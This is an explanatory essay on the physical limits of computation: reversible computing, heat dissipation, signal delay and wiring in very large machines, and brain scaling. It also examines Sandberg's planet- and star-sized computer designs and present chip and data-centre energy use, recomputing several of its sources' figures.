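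1. The machine runs the program forwards and keeps enough information to undo each step. When it adds 3 and 5, for example, it keeps the 3 along with the 8, because subtracting one from the other gives back the 5.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. This is reversible because the machine could later cancel the copy against the original.
3. It runs the program backwards, undoing each step, until its working memory is blank again.

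The machine ends with the original input and the answer. The minimum heat from later clearing the answer depends on the answer's length, not on the number of steps taken to compute it. Clearing a thousand-bit answer takes only a thousand erasures, even if the calculation took a trillion steps.

Running the program twice doubles the time, and the machine needs enough memory to record every step. It can use less memory by taking longer. To do this, it divides the program into stretches and saves its state at the end of each one. It runs the first stretch, runs the second, and then runs the first backwards to clear the saved state in between, so two stretches take three runs. Repeating this at larger and larger scales covers 2^n stretches in 3^n runs, with only about n + 1 saved states at any time. A program of a million stretches would need 21 saved states but 3.5 billion runs. Sandberg cites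 a better compromise, in which a program needing time T and memory S can run reversibly in a time proportional to T and a memory of about S × T^a. Here a can be as small as you like, but the program takes longer as a gets smaller.

Even a reversible machine has to erase some bits to correct errors caused by noise. Correction is irreversible because it turns many different wrong states into the one right state. The machine can't undo an error as it would undo a step of its own program, since it has no record of what the noise did. High energy barriers make such errors rare.

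Information from outside causes a similar problem. A machine can reverse its own calculations but not the events it measures, such as the weather, so it must either store its readings forever or erase them. Erasing them must release some heat, but a machine that took in and erased a billion bits a second at room temperature would need to release only 3 × 10^-12 watts.

Speed is a more serious obstacle. An ordinary circuit connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and wastes about as much energy as the wire stores. Raising the voltage gradually wastes less, and the loss per operation falls in proportion to the speed. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers moved charge through a resistor this way, without erasing information, and lost much less than kT ln 2. In a reversible circuit, halving the clock speed cuts the power to a quarter.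 Two chips at half speed can then do the work of one with half the power, as von Hippel (2025) explains in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, but this requires twice as many chips. Hannah Earley showed in 2022 that some heat always remains at any useful speed (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Earley is now chief technology officer of Vaire, a company founded in London in 2021 to build reversible chips. Its first test chip, Ice River, has a resonator that works rather like a pendulum. The resonator supplies a voltage that rises and falls smoothly, and it takes back part of the energy after each cycle. Michael Frank, who built reversible test circuits at MIT in the 1990s and now works for Vaire, calls Ice River the first to combine reversible logic and this kind of power supply on one chip, according to Science News' *This experimental computer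 chip reuses energy*.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "energy-recovery factors" at 500 MHz of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. This means that a conventional driver for the same circuit wastes 1.77 or 1.41 times as much energy as Vaire's chip, so the chip saves 44% for the capacitors but only 29% for the adder. The adder's figure agrees with the saving of about 30% that TechRadar reports from a test in August 2025. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, which would have matched Vaire's claim in May 2025 that it could halve the electricity many computations need. Kahn (2025), reporting that claim in *Fortune*, noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

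The savings show that the principle works in an ordinary manufacturing process, but they are far smaller than the factor of a million or more that Landauer's bound allows. The adder is also not a fair test of what reversible logic can do. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised while it concentrated on the resonator. Its second chip aims to compete with conventional ones on performance, power and area. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's early silicon as a proof of concept rather than a commercial product. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

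### How large a machine can get before it melts

A machine also has to get rid of the heat it produces. In space, it can do so only by radiation. Suppose a sphere of radius R produces P watts in every cubic metre. Its total heat output is P times its volume, or (4/3)πR³P. A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. The whole sphere therefore radiates 4πR²σT⁴. Setting the two equal gives the largest radius at which the temperature stays at T:

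R = 3σT⁴/P

A machine's heat output grows as the cube of its radius but its surface area only as the square, so a large machine has to produce less heat per cubic metre than a small one. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* takes 3600 kelvin as the highest temperature that molecular matter can stand without melting. At that temperature, a machine producing 10^8 watts per cubic metre, about the density of a modern processor, can have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. One with the power density of the human brain, about 14,300 watts per cubic metre, can have a radius of up to 2 kilometres. Both figures are optimistic, because they assume that heat flows freely from the centre to the surface.

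No known computer works at 3600 kelvin, and the size falls steeply with temperature:

| Surface temperature | Largest radius at 10^8 W per cubic metre | Largest radius at the brain's power density |
|---|---|---|
| 3600 K | 29 cm | 2 km |
| 1000 K | 1.7 mm | 12 m |
| 300 K | 0.014 mm | 10 cm |

A ball of brain tissue in deep space could be only slightly larger than a human head before it heated up past room temperature. A machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, roughly that of the Earth, could produce no more than about 5 watts of heat per cubic metre, even if it ran at 3600 kelvin.

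Reversible machines can be much larger if they run slowly, because slowing them down sharply reduces the heat they produce. The same blog post considers a design based on quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons, which would produce about 62,000 watts per cubic metre. At 3600 kelvin, its largest radius is about 460 metres. Slowing it to 3% of full speed cuts the heat per cubic metre a thousandfold, which allows a radius of about 460 kilometres. Each part works 30 times more slowly, but the machine can have a billion times as many parts, so it performs about 30 million times as many operations per second. It also needs a billion times as much material and emits a million times as much heat. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile when matter is plentiful and the work doesn't require a single long chain of steps to finish quickly.

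Even a machine that erases nothing else must erase bits to correct errors, which eventually limits its size. Sandberg calculates the largest radius for a reversible machine in which noise flips a few bits. If causes other than heat flip one bit in a million every second, as in his example, the best temperature is about 475 kelvin. A much colder machine radiates too little heat from its surface, while in a much hotter one heat causes too many errors. With his modest memory density of 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre, the maximum radius is larger than that of Jupiter's orbit. With the density of Drexler's molecular memory, 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, the same formula gives only about 300 metres. Present-day memory chips have far lower error rates than Sandberg assumes, and a lower rate would allow a larger machine.

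Active cooling removes the need to radiate from the machine's own surface. Pumps can carry a coolant through the interior and out to separate radiators, but the pipes take up room. In the blog post's model, each square metre of pipe carries away X watts. If V(R) is the volume of computing matter within radius R, the pipes that cross the surface at R must carry the heat of everything inside it, PV(R), and so take up an area of PV(R)/X. The rest of that surface is free for computing:

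V′(R) = 4πR² − PV(R)/X

In a large machine, the volume of computing matter grows only as R², so the pipes take up a growing share of the interior. For the quantum-dot design with a radius of one kilometre and X = 10^5 watts per square metre, computing matter fills about 0.5% of the sphere. (The post gives 0.1%, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) At 3% of full speed, computing matter fills 86%.

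At full speed, the one-kilometre machine would give off about 1.3 × 10^12 watts of heat. Flat radiator panels emitting from both sides at 300 kelvin would have to cover about 1,400 square kilometres, a little less than Greater London. Sandberg suggests putting the panels in a ring around the machine, with pipes leading down to it.

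## Signal delay and wiring: why a larger mind is a slower or looser one

Coolant pipes push the parts of a machine further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so it can cross a chip in less than a nanosecond, but it would take about 40 milliseconds to cross an Earth-sized machine.

How much a delay matters depends on how much work a machine could have done in the meantime. Sandberg measures this with a ratio:

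S = length / (speed × time)

The length is the distance across the system, the speed is that of its signals, and the time is one cycle, roughly the time a part takes for one step. S is the number of steps a part could take while a signal crosses the system. If S is well below 1, every part can use the latest results from every other part. If S is a million, a part that needs a result from the far side must wait a million steps or work on something else.

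| System | Length | Signal speed | Cycle time | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 100 m/s | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Microprocessor | 1 cm | a tenth of light speed | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Planet-sized machine | 12,000 km | light speed | 1 nanosecond | 40 million |

The figure for the brain is rough. Sandberg's later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives a range of 0.1 to 10, because delays between parts of the brain range from a few to about 100 milliseconds. The figure for the microprocessor also comes from the post. Many processors now run at 3 billion cycles a second or more, which raises their S to about 1.

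S also depends on which cycle time we use. Sandberg gives the Internet an S of about 3, which is right only for a cycle of about a millisecond. For the processors connected to it, whose cycles are measured in nanoseconds, S is in the millions. A person loading a web page hardly notices the delay, but a processor could do a great deal of work in that time.

### Staying in step

Suppose every part of a spherical machine has to hear from every other part within one cycle, t. The longest path through a sphere of radius R is 2R, and light takes 2R/c to cover it, where c is the speed of light. The machine can therefore stay in step only if

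R < tc/2

If a signal must be able to cross a machine within one cycle, the machine's radius can be at most tc/2, where t is the cycle time and c is the speed of light. If a part has to send a request and receive the reply within the cycle, the limit is half that, tc/4. With a cycle of one nanosecond, the largest radius is 15 centimetres, or 7.5 if parts need replies. With a cycle of one femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), about the fastest that molecules can switch, the largest radius is 0.15 micrometres. A machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres would need a cycle of 0.04 seconds, so it could take only 25 steps a second.

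A slow machine can still do more total work than a fast one. If the cycle is ten times longer, the machine's maximum radius is ten times larger, which leaves room for a thousand times as many parts. Each part runs at a tenth of the speed, so the machine performs a hundred times as many operations per second. Delay and heat therefore both favour large, slow machines for the same kind of work.

Smaller parts also allow more computation in the same volume. By the same reasoning as Jordan's signalling limit, a part of size r can take at most c/r steps per second. About 1/r³ such parts fit into a unit of volume, so together they can take up to about c/r⁴ steps per second. Halving the size of the parts raises this limit sixteenfold, although very small parts make more errors.

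The relevant time for a mind may be much longer than the cycle time of its parts. The human mind takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to something. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed on a computer could be 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before the speed of light slowed it down. If the mind ran a thousand times faster, it would have to fit within 30 kilometres, and at Bostrom's figure of ten million times human speed, within 3 metres.

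### How wires crowd out processors

The wires that carry the signals also take up room. Suppose a machine of radius r has N processors, each with links to k others, and a share p of the links are long-range. Since each link joins two processors, there are pkN/2 long links. If each has a cross-section a and a length roughly equal to r, their total volume is about

V = pkNar/2

If the number of processors N grows in proportion to the machine's volume, then N grows as r³ and the volume of the wires V grows as r⁴. The machine's volume grows only as r³, so beyond some size the wires would not fit inside it.

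Sandberg works this out for a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Each processor is about 0.3 millimetres wide and has 100 links, of which only one is long-range. Each long link is only a tenth of a micrometre wide, but the wires still take up about 2,200 times as much room as the processors. Sandberg therefore puts the processors in a thin layer around the outside. The ratio of wire volume to processor volume is proportional to the radius, so in a machine with the same parts and a radius of only about 4 kilometres, wires would still fill half the space.

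The estimate may be too generous because it assumes optical links a tenth of a micrometre wide. That is less than the wavelength of visible light, and a fibre that thin can't usually confine the light it carries.

Processors must therefore be spread more thinly in a larger machine with the same pattern of links. Once wires fill nearly all the space, the number of processors grows only as the square of the radius. Doubling the radius then gives eight times the volume but only four times as many processors. Coolant pipes have the same effect, and a large machine may need both pipes and wires.

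Sandberg's design already saves a great deal of wire because it is a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few distant ones let a message reach any processor in a few hops. *Making BREAD* describes a similar structure in the brain, where two distant neurons in the cortex are very unlikely to be directly connected, but a signal can pass between them through only a few others. If every processor were linked to every other, the number of links would grow as r⁶ and the volume of wire as r⁷. Using fewer long links saves space, but messages then pass through more processors, and each one adds a delay.

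### The energy cost of moving data

Moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a review by Dally and colleagues, which found that a chip may use about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers. Fetching the two numbers from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. That is 2 × 10^-11 joules per bit, about seven billion times Landauer's bound at room temperature.

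Part of the reason is distance. A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, and a wire twice as long takes about twice the energy. Programmers can save energy by using each number many times once the chip has fetched it. By Dally's figures, a program must perform about 64,000 additions for every pair of numbers it fetches before arithmetic uses as much energy as fetching.

Physics allows communication with much less energy. A signal has to carry at least about kT of energy per unit of information to stand out from noise at temperature T, but Sandberg notes that the machine doesn't have to lose all of that energy as heat. One watt of light between two one-square-metre plates a metre apart could carry up to 1.6 × 10^21 bits per second. At that rate, a machine could read a memory of 10^23 bits in about a minute, compared with thousands of years at 10^12 bits per second. A simpler receiver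 that recorded only the energy and arrival time of each photon would need about six days.

Better engineering could reduce the energy communication takes and increase the data a link can carry, but it can't shorten the time light takes to cross a given distance. Sandberg quotes an old saying among network engineers that money can cure bandwidth problems, but delays are harder to cure because the speed of light is fixed.

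The brain also spends more energy on communication than on computation, according to *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021). A preprint of the same work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts long-distance communication at 3.5 watts and computation at 0.1 watts, out of the 20 watts usually quoted for the whole brain.

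The ratio of 35 is uncertain. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much. The ratio depends even more on how computation and communication are defined. A chip has separate circuits for arithmetic and for moving data, but the parts of a neuron that combine signals also carry them from one end of the cell to the other. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) counted communication inside the neuron separately from computation and concluded that communication used 99.998% of the energy, about 50,000 times as much as computation. In all these estimates, communication uses far more energy than computation, but they come from overlapping groups of researchers, so they don't independently confirm one another.

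### What larger brains give up

In nerve fibres (axons) insulated by a fatty sheath of myelin, signal speed is roughly proportional to the fibre's thickness. If a brain doubles in width, a fibre that crosses it must be twice as long, and it must also be twice as thick to deliver its signals in the same time. The fibre then takes up eight times as much space. The brain's volume has also grown eightfold, so there is room for the same number of long fibres but not for extra ones to serve the extra neurons. Thick fibres also use more energy, even when carrying no signals, as *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* points out.

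*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most axons are about as thick in large brains as in small ones, but that large brains also have a small number of thicker ones. The thickest axon in its human sample was 9 micrometres across, compared with 6.5 in a macaque. Most long-distance signals must therefore take longer in a larger brain, as *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* argues.

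The thick fibres may be enough to keep the timing of some activity similar in larger brains. Many brain rhythms have similar frequencies in large and small species, and *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* describes evidence that thicker, better insulated axons make up for the greater distances. The fastest fibres cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, according to measurements cited in *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014).

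Long fibres make up most of the brain's white matter, while grey matter contains the cell bodies and local connections. Hofman reports that in monkeys and apes, including humans, grey matter grows almost in proportion to brain volume, while white matter grows faster, as brain volume to the power of 1.24. White matter takes up 9% of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35% in humans. It would take up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, which is about twice the human size.

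Keeping gray and white matter apart may reduce signal delays. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* suggests that long fibres running through local circuits would take up space between the neurons and so lengthen local delays. Sandberg's layer of processors around a core of wires has a similar layout.

Even with all this extra white matter, larger brains are less well connected. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) compared brain scans from 14 primate species, from the Senegal galago, with a cerebrum of 2.6 cubic centimetres, to humans. They divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and traced the connections between them by inferring the paths of fibres from the movement of water. In the galago, 52% of the possible pairs of regions had a connection, compared with 31–37% in the great apes, including humans. Connections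 shorter than a fifth of the brain's length made up 36% of the total in the galago and 60% in humans.

The corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, is smaller relative to the cortex in larger brains. The galago has one square centimetre of it for every 90 square centimetres of cortex, while humans have one for every 211. Larger brains also had longer communication paths, tighter local clusters and greater differences between left and right. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* suggests that long delays could explain such specialisation, since keeping related information close together saves time.

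The comparison is limited because the tracing method misses some real connections and reports some false ones, and because the data for seven of the 14 species come from one animal each. Ardesch and colleagues also note that the relation between white and grey matter doesn't hold in hoofed mammals.

Hofman argues that these trade-offs set a maximum useful size for the human brain. In his model, processing capacity peaks at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size. Beyond that, the growing cortex and its wiring leave less and less room for the rest of the brain, and none at about 8,750 cubic centimetres. He also cites a model by Cochrane and colleagues, in which the best size is about twice the present one and the human brain is within 20–30% of the greatest possible capacity. They found that heat and energy supply alone would probably not limit the brain's size until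 it was at least ten times larger, so delay and wiring are the tighter limits.

The figure of 3,500 cubic centimetres is weak evidence for a general limit. Hofman infers the peak from the volume left for the parts of the brain outside the cortex, which is only an indirect measure of how well the brain works. He also assumes that the brain keeps its present design. Elephants already have brains larger than 3,500 cubic centimetres. A machine's signals can travel about three million times faster than the brain's, so neither model can be used to work out how large a machine should be.

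### Whether delay limits the size of a mind

A mind that must act as a single unit at every step can have a radius of at most tc/2. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* accepts this limit for machines that must stay in step, but denies that every large machine must do so. A designer could divide the machine into small groups of processors that each stay in step internally and exchange results with other groups less often. These groups could form larger groups that exchange results less often still. Such a hierarchy has no maximum size, but its highest levels become slower as it grows.

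Sandberg argues that the brain already works this way. Fast, low-level systems handle much of perception and movement, and slower systems adjust them. He says people still feel that they act promptly because they credit their conscious minds with what lower levels did several hundred milliseconds earlier. He conjectures that a hierarchy with more levels could support a much larger mind that still seemed unified to itself.

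The brain is only limited evidence for this, because its S is about 1, while a planet-sized machine with nanosecond cycles would have an S of 40 million. Sandberg also points out that patients still experience themselves as one person after surgeons cut their corpus callosum, which suggests that a mind can seem unified with much less internal communication than usual. But in experiments, many of these patients can't name an object shown only to the right half of the brain, although they can pick it out with the left hand. A very large mind might likewise believe it was one mind while its parts had little access to each other's knowledge.

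A hierarchy also can't speed up reasoning in which each step needs the latest results from the whole machine. Suppose a calculation has a million such steps, each of which must wait for a signal to cross the machine. A machine with a radius of 15 centimetres could finish in a millisecond, while one with a radius of 6,000 kilometres would take 11 hours. The larger machine could run the calculation in one small region, but then the rest of its processors and memory would contribute nothing. Training an AI model raises a similar difficulty, because the chips have to combine their results at every step.

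Signal delay barely slows work that splits into independent parts. If a planet-sized machine tests a billion designs for an engine, each group of processors can test its own share and report only the best. If the groups work for an hour between reports, a delay of 0.04 seconds wastes about 0.001 per cent of their time. Simulating the weather is almost as easy to spread out, because each region of the atmosphere affects only its neighbours at each step, so the processors handling it rarely need data from far away.

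The parts of a large machine can also keep local copies of shared knowledge. This works well for settled facts, such as the boiling point of water, but poorly for conclusions that another part has only just reached, because a signal from the far side of a planet-sized machine takes at least 40 million nanosecond cycles to arrive.

Whether the result counts as one mind depends partly on how quickly we expect a mind to reach a decision. If minds ran at ten million times human speed on opposite sides of a planet-sized machine, a message between them would take what felt like four or five days, and a reply would take as long again. They could share a library and work on the same projects, but they would be more like scientists corresponding by post than like two halves of a brain.

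The slowness of the whole could also be useful. According to the blog post, a large enough hierarchy would have slow levels as well as fast ones, so a civilisation of very fast minds could deal with outside events at a convenient pace, even if the outside world seemed to stand still to its individual members. This answers the claim, sometimes made, that such a civilisation would ignore the outside world because it seemed frozen.

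## What a planet-sized or star-sized computer could do

A planet-sized computer would be limited by heat, delay and wiring at the same time, and it would also have to support its own weight. Sandberg's 1999 paper ends with three designs for giant computers, called Zeus, Uranos and Chronos. Zeus is the diamond-like sphere whose wires take up about 2,200 times as much space as its processors.

### Zeus

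Zeus has a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Its builders would have to collect the carbon from the cores of giant planets or from a star. Gravity stops them from making it much larger. Sandberg assumes that diamond collapses when the work of pushing two neighbouring atoms together equals the energy of the bond between them. For a bond of energy E and length l, this happens at a pressure of about E/l³, or 1.6 million atmospheres. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere is

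P = 2πGρ²R²/3

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density and R the radius. A ball of solid diamond reaches the critical pressure at a radius of 9,760 kilometres. A lighter structure could be bigger, since half the density allows twice the radius and four times the mass.

The whole machine runs at 4 kelvin, one degree above its surroundings. The formula for a radiating sphere, minus the heat absorbed from space, gives a net heat loss of only about 10^10 watts, or ten millionths of a watt per square metre of surface. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) puts the largest data centre now operating, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. So a computer heavier than the Earth would run on about as much power as eleven data centres of that size.

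At 4 kelvin, 10^10 watts is enough for at most 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second. Zeus has about 5 × 10^28 processing nodes, each of which could take 10^12 steps per second. If the nodes share the erasures equally, each can make about 5,000 per second, or one for every 200 million steps, so Zeus has to compute almost entirely reversibly.

The same 10^10 watts must also power error handling and communication. Heat causes hardly any errors, because at 4 kelvin a chemical bond's energy is about 1,800 times the thermal energy kT. Cosmic rays are a bigger danger, so Sandberg surrounds Zeus with a shield. Communication is harder to power. Zeus has about 2.5 × 10^30 links, and a signal needs at least kT of energy per bit. If the machine lost all of that energy as heat, each link could carry only about 70 bits per second. Sandberg expects the loss to be a few orders of magnitude smaller, which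 might allow tens of thousands of bits per second.

Zeus could erase far more bits if it were warmer. The heat it radiates rises as the fourth power of its temperature, while the energy needed to erase a bit rises only in proportion to temperature, so the number of bits it can erase each second rises as the cube. At 300 kelvin, Zeus could erase 600,000 times as many bits, but it would need more than 20,000 times the power humanity now uses.

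### Uranos and Chronos

Uranos is a Dyson sphere, a swarm of computers and solar collectors orbiting a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance. It is built from all the solar system's matter outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium. Several of Sandberg's published figures for Zeus and Uranos do not follow from his assumptions, so the table also gives recalculated values.

| | Zeus, printed | Zeus, recalculated | Uranos, printed | Uranos, recalculated |
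|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (kg) | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Processing nodes | 5 × 10^37 | 5 × 10^28 | 10^39 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Memory (bits) | 10^47 | 7 × 10^45 | 10^52 | 2 × 10^50 |
| Power (watts) | 10^10 | 10^10 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Bit erasures per second | 2.6 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^32 | 7.9 × 10^45 | 3.2 × 10^46 |
| Typical internal delay | 0.03 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

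The worst error is in the number of nodes. Each node is a cube about 0.3 millimetres wide, and the nodes fill about one part in 2,200 of Zeus's volume, so Zeus has room for only a billionth as many as Sandberg says. The printed memory figures allow only one or two atoms per bit, while the recalculated ones use the density of Drexler's molecular memory. Uranos is supposed to turn 30% of its star's light into useful power, which would give four times the printed power figure.

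Sandberg also says that Uranos can erase 10^22 times as many bits as Zeus. His figures give a ratio of 3 × 10^13, and using the corrected power raises it to about 10^14. None of these mistakes affects Zeus's heat budget, so the argument for reversible computing still holds.

Uranos needs reversible computing much less. If each node is a single processor taking 10^12 steps per second, Uranos can erase more than ten bits at every step. Its weakness is delay, since a message between distant nodes takes 11 minutes on average. Sandberg suggests using Uranos for processing and keeping machines like Zeus in orbit outside it as archives.

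Chronos packs 5 × 10^35 kilograms, half the original mass of a star cluster, into a ball of quark matter with a radius of 100 kilometres, and relies on rapid rotation to keep it from collapsing. By Sandberg's own formula, a non-rotating body of that mass becomes a black hole at a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, so it is very doubtful that Chronos could exist.

### How many brains they amount to

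Suppose a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and each FLOP erases 10 bits. Matching one brain then takes 10^16 erasures per second. If every erasure uses Landauer's minimum energy and all the power goes into erasing, Zeus could match 2.6 × 10^16 brains, or about three million for every person alive. Uranos, with the corrected power, could match about 3 × 10^30 brains.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If each FLOP takes several hundred logic gates and each gate dissipates 46 kT to keep its signal reliable, Zeus's capacity falls to the equivalent of about 2 × 10^13 brains. With today's chips, at 10^13 FLOP per joule, Zeus's 10^10 watts would support the equivalent of only 100 million brains. The same power would run 500 million biological human brains at 20 watts each.

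If Zeus computes reversibly and each node performs one FLOP at every step, it reaches 5 × 10^40 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^25 brain-equivalents, and gives off no more heat than before. The estimates for this machine therefore range over almost eighteen orders of magnitude, and they depend far more on how much information it erases than on its size.

### Shells within shells

Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, proposed surrounding a star with several layers of computers, nested like Russian dolls. He described the paper as a work in progress without peer review. According to *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message to the Extropians list, each layer would run on the waste heat of the warmer layer inside it, and different materials suit different temperatures. The message estimates that a single layer might use about 30% of the star's energy, while a nested design might use 80–90% and have 10^15 to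 10^16 times the thinking capacity of humanity.

Every layer must eventually radiate all the energy it takes in, so the outer layers receive as much power as the inner ones. Wright (2023) found in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that reusing this energy still doesn't help a computer working at Landauer's bound.

The outgoing radiation has to carry away the entropy from the erasures. Radiation with power L and temperature T carries entropy at a rate of (4/3)L/T. Starlight arrives with some entropy already, so the most erasures per second that a single shell can perform is

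r = (4/3) × L/(k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

where T* is the temperature of the star's surface and T that of the shell. For a shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance, this is about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second, four times the corrected figure for Uranos.

Now put another shell inside it, at temperature T₁, and call the outer shell's temperature T₂. Adding up the brackets for the two shells gives

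(1/T₁ − 1/T*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T*

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the two shells together do exactly as much computation as the outer shell could do alone. The inner shell only adds to the work of building and maintaining the machine.

With less than ideal engines, adding an inner shell reduces the total computation. Wright considers an engine that can take in heat only at a finite rate, with an efficiency of 1 − √(T_cold/T_hot). If the star is at 6,000 kelvin and the outer shell is at 300 kelvin, adding an inner shell at 1,000 kelvin cuts the total by about 19%, because the outer shell then receives much cooler radiation.

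Nesting shells can increase the total computation if the computers use far more energy per operation than Landauer's bound, as present ones do. The energy per operation then hardly depends on temperature, so the number of operations depends on the total work the shells can extract. An ideal shell at 300 kelvin extracts 95% of the star's output as work. Adding an inner shell at 1,000 kelvin raises the total to 153%. The total can exceed 100% without violating conservation of energy because the inner computers turn their work back into heat, which the outer shell uses again. The inner shell would need less than 1% of the outer one's area.

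Bradbury's design probably belongs to this case. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the capacity claimed in the message implies only about 2 to 20 times as many operations per joule as today's chips perform. So Wright's result shows that nesting is pointless for an ideal computer, but doesn't rule out nesting for the kind Bradbury seems to have in mind.

Extra material adds little computation either way. A larger shell is cooler, but the number of erasures grows only as the square root of its radius, while its mass grows as the square of the radius. Doubling the mass therefore adds only about 20% to the computation. Sandberg calculated that the best single shell around the Sun would be 629 light-hours out, at 6 kelvin, and called it impractical. All the material of Uranos spread over that shell would come to about 0.03 grams per square metre.

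A small amount of material works best very close to the star, where it catches more light, even though it runs hot. Nothing built so far comes close to either case. Wright puts the total area of solar panels in Earth orbit at very roughly a tenth of a square kilometre.

Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a looser structure proposed by Laughlin and Adams, a computer made from a cloud of dust around an ageing star. It would be about as large as the solar system, with a temperature of around 100 kelvin. Astronomers might recognise it by its single temperature, because natural dust clouds give off a wider range of wavelengths than it would.

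### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing bits will take less energy as the universe expands and cools. In about 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature will reach its final value of 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, and a joule will then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it does now. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore save its energy and wait. The paper suggests this as a reason why we see no aliens, who may be dormant until conditions improve.

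Much of that gain disappears in the paper's more realistic cases, because a working computer heats itself. Even a machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies, using one watt in total, would stay at about 3 × 10^-11 kelvin. Below 10^-8 kelvin, further cooling also stops making the memory more reliable, because bits flip through quantum tunnelling rather than heat. A machine at 10^-8 kelvin would gain a factor of about 3 × 10^8 over one at 3 kelvin. If protons decay after 10^33 years, the civilisation would have to use its energy sooner and run its computers warmer, which would reduce the gain to a factor of about 400,000.

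Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected to the argument itself. (Bennett is the physicist who showed how to compute without erasing.) The waiting argument assumes that the entropy from erasing bits has to go into the background radiation. But the universe is full of matter that can still absorb entropy, such as hot and cold bodies that have not yet reached the same temperature. An engine running between two of them can power the erasures and put the entropy into the colder one. The number of bits they can erase this way is

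(S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

where S is their present entropy and S_max is the most they could have with the same energy. The background temperature does not appear in the formula, so nothing is lost by erasing the bits today.

Waiting pays only when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. Suppose this exhausted matter has heat capacity C and temperature T_R, and the background has cooled to T. The civilisation can then erase

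N = C/(k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

more bits. If T is a thousandth of T_R, the bracket comes to about 992. A civilisation that instead exploited every slight fall in temperature as it happened would get almost nothing, because the yield from each small step is proportional to the square of the step.

The objection is convincing as thermodynamics, and it reverses the original conclusion about aliens. Bennett and colleagues point out that the falling temperature gives a civilisation another reason to be active now, taking control of as much matter as possible, since even matter that has run down can enclose some background radiation for later use. They also warn that their model is crude. In the real universe, the background radiation becomes so thin that a machine may exchange heat with it extremely slowly, so waiting for lower temperatures might still bring no benefit.

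### Planets and asteroids

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be hard to build and that asteroid-sized ones are far easier. Processors tend to be hot and small, so he expects any planet-sized machine to compute reversibly or to be mostly passive storage. Zeus fits both descriptions. Even if it used every erasure available to it for the task, overwriting its memory once would take more than 800,000 years.

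A version of Zeus with a hundredth of the radius, 90 kilometres, would be much easier to build. It would need only a millionth of the material, but it would have a ten-thousandth of the surface area, so at 4 kelvin it could erase a ten-thousandth as many bits per second. Its wires would take up 22 times as much room as its nodes, instead of 2,200 times, so it would also have about a ten-thousandth as many nodes. Per kilogram, it would have a hundred times as many nodes as Zeus and could erase a hundred times as many bits. Signals would cross it in 0.6 milliseconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and 10 erasures per FLOP, it would still match 2.6 trillion brains, about 300 for every person alive.

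## How far present chips and data centres are from their limits

The largest computers so far are data centres, buildings that hold hundreds of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. They reach limits much sooner than Zeus or Uranos would, because of how transistors work, how fast chips can exchange data and how much electricity a site can get.

### Where a chip's energy goes

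A chip computes by charging and discharging transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires between them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical energies for modern chips. CMOS is the standard kind of transistor circuit, and a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules.

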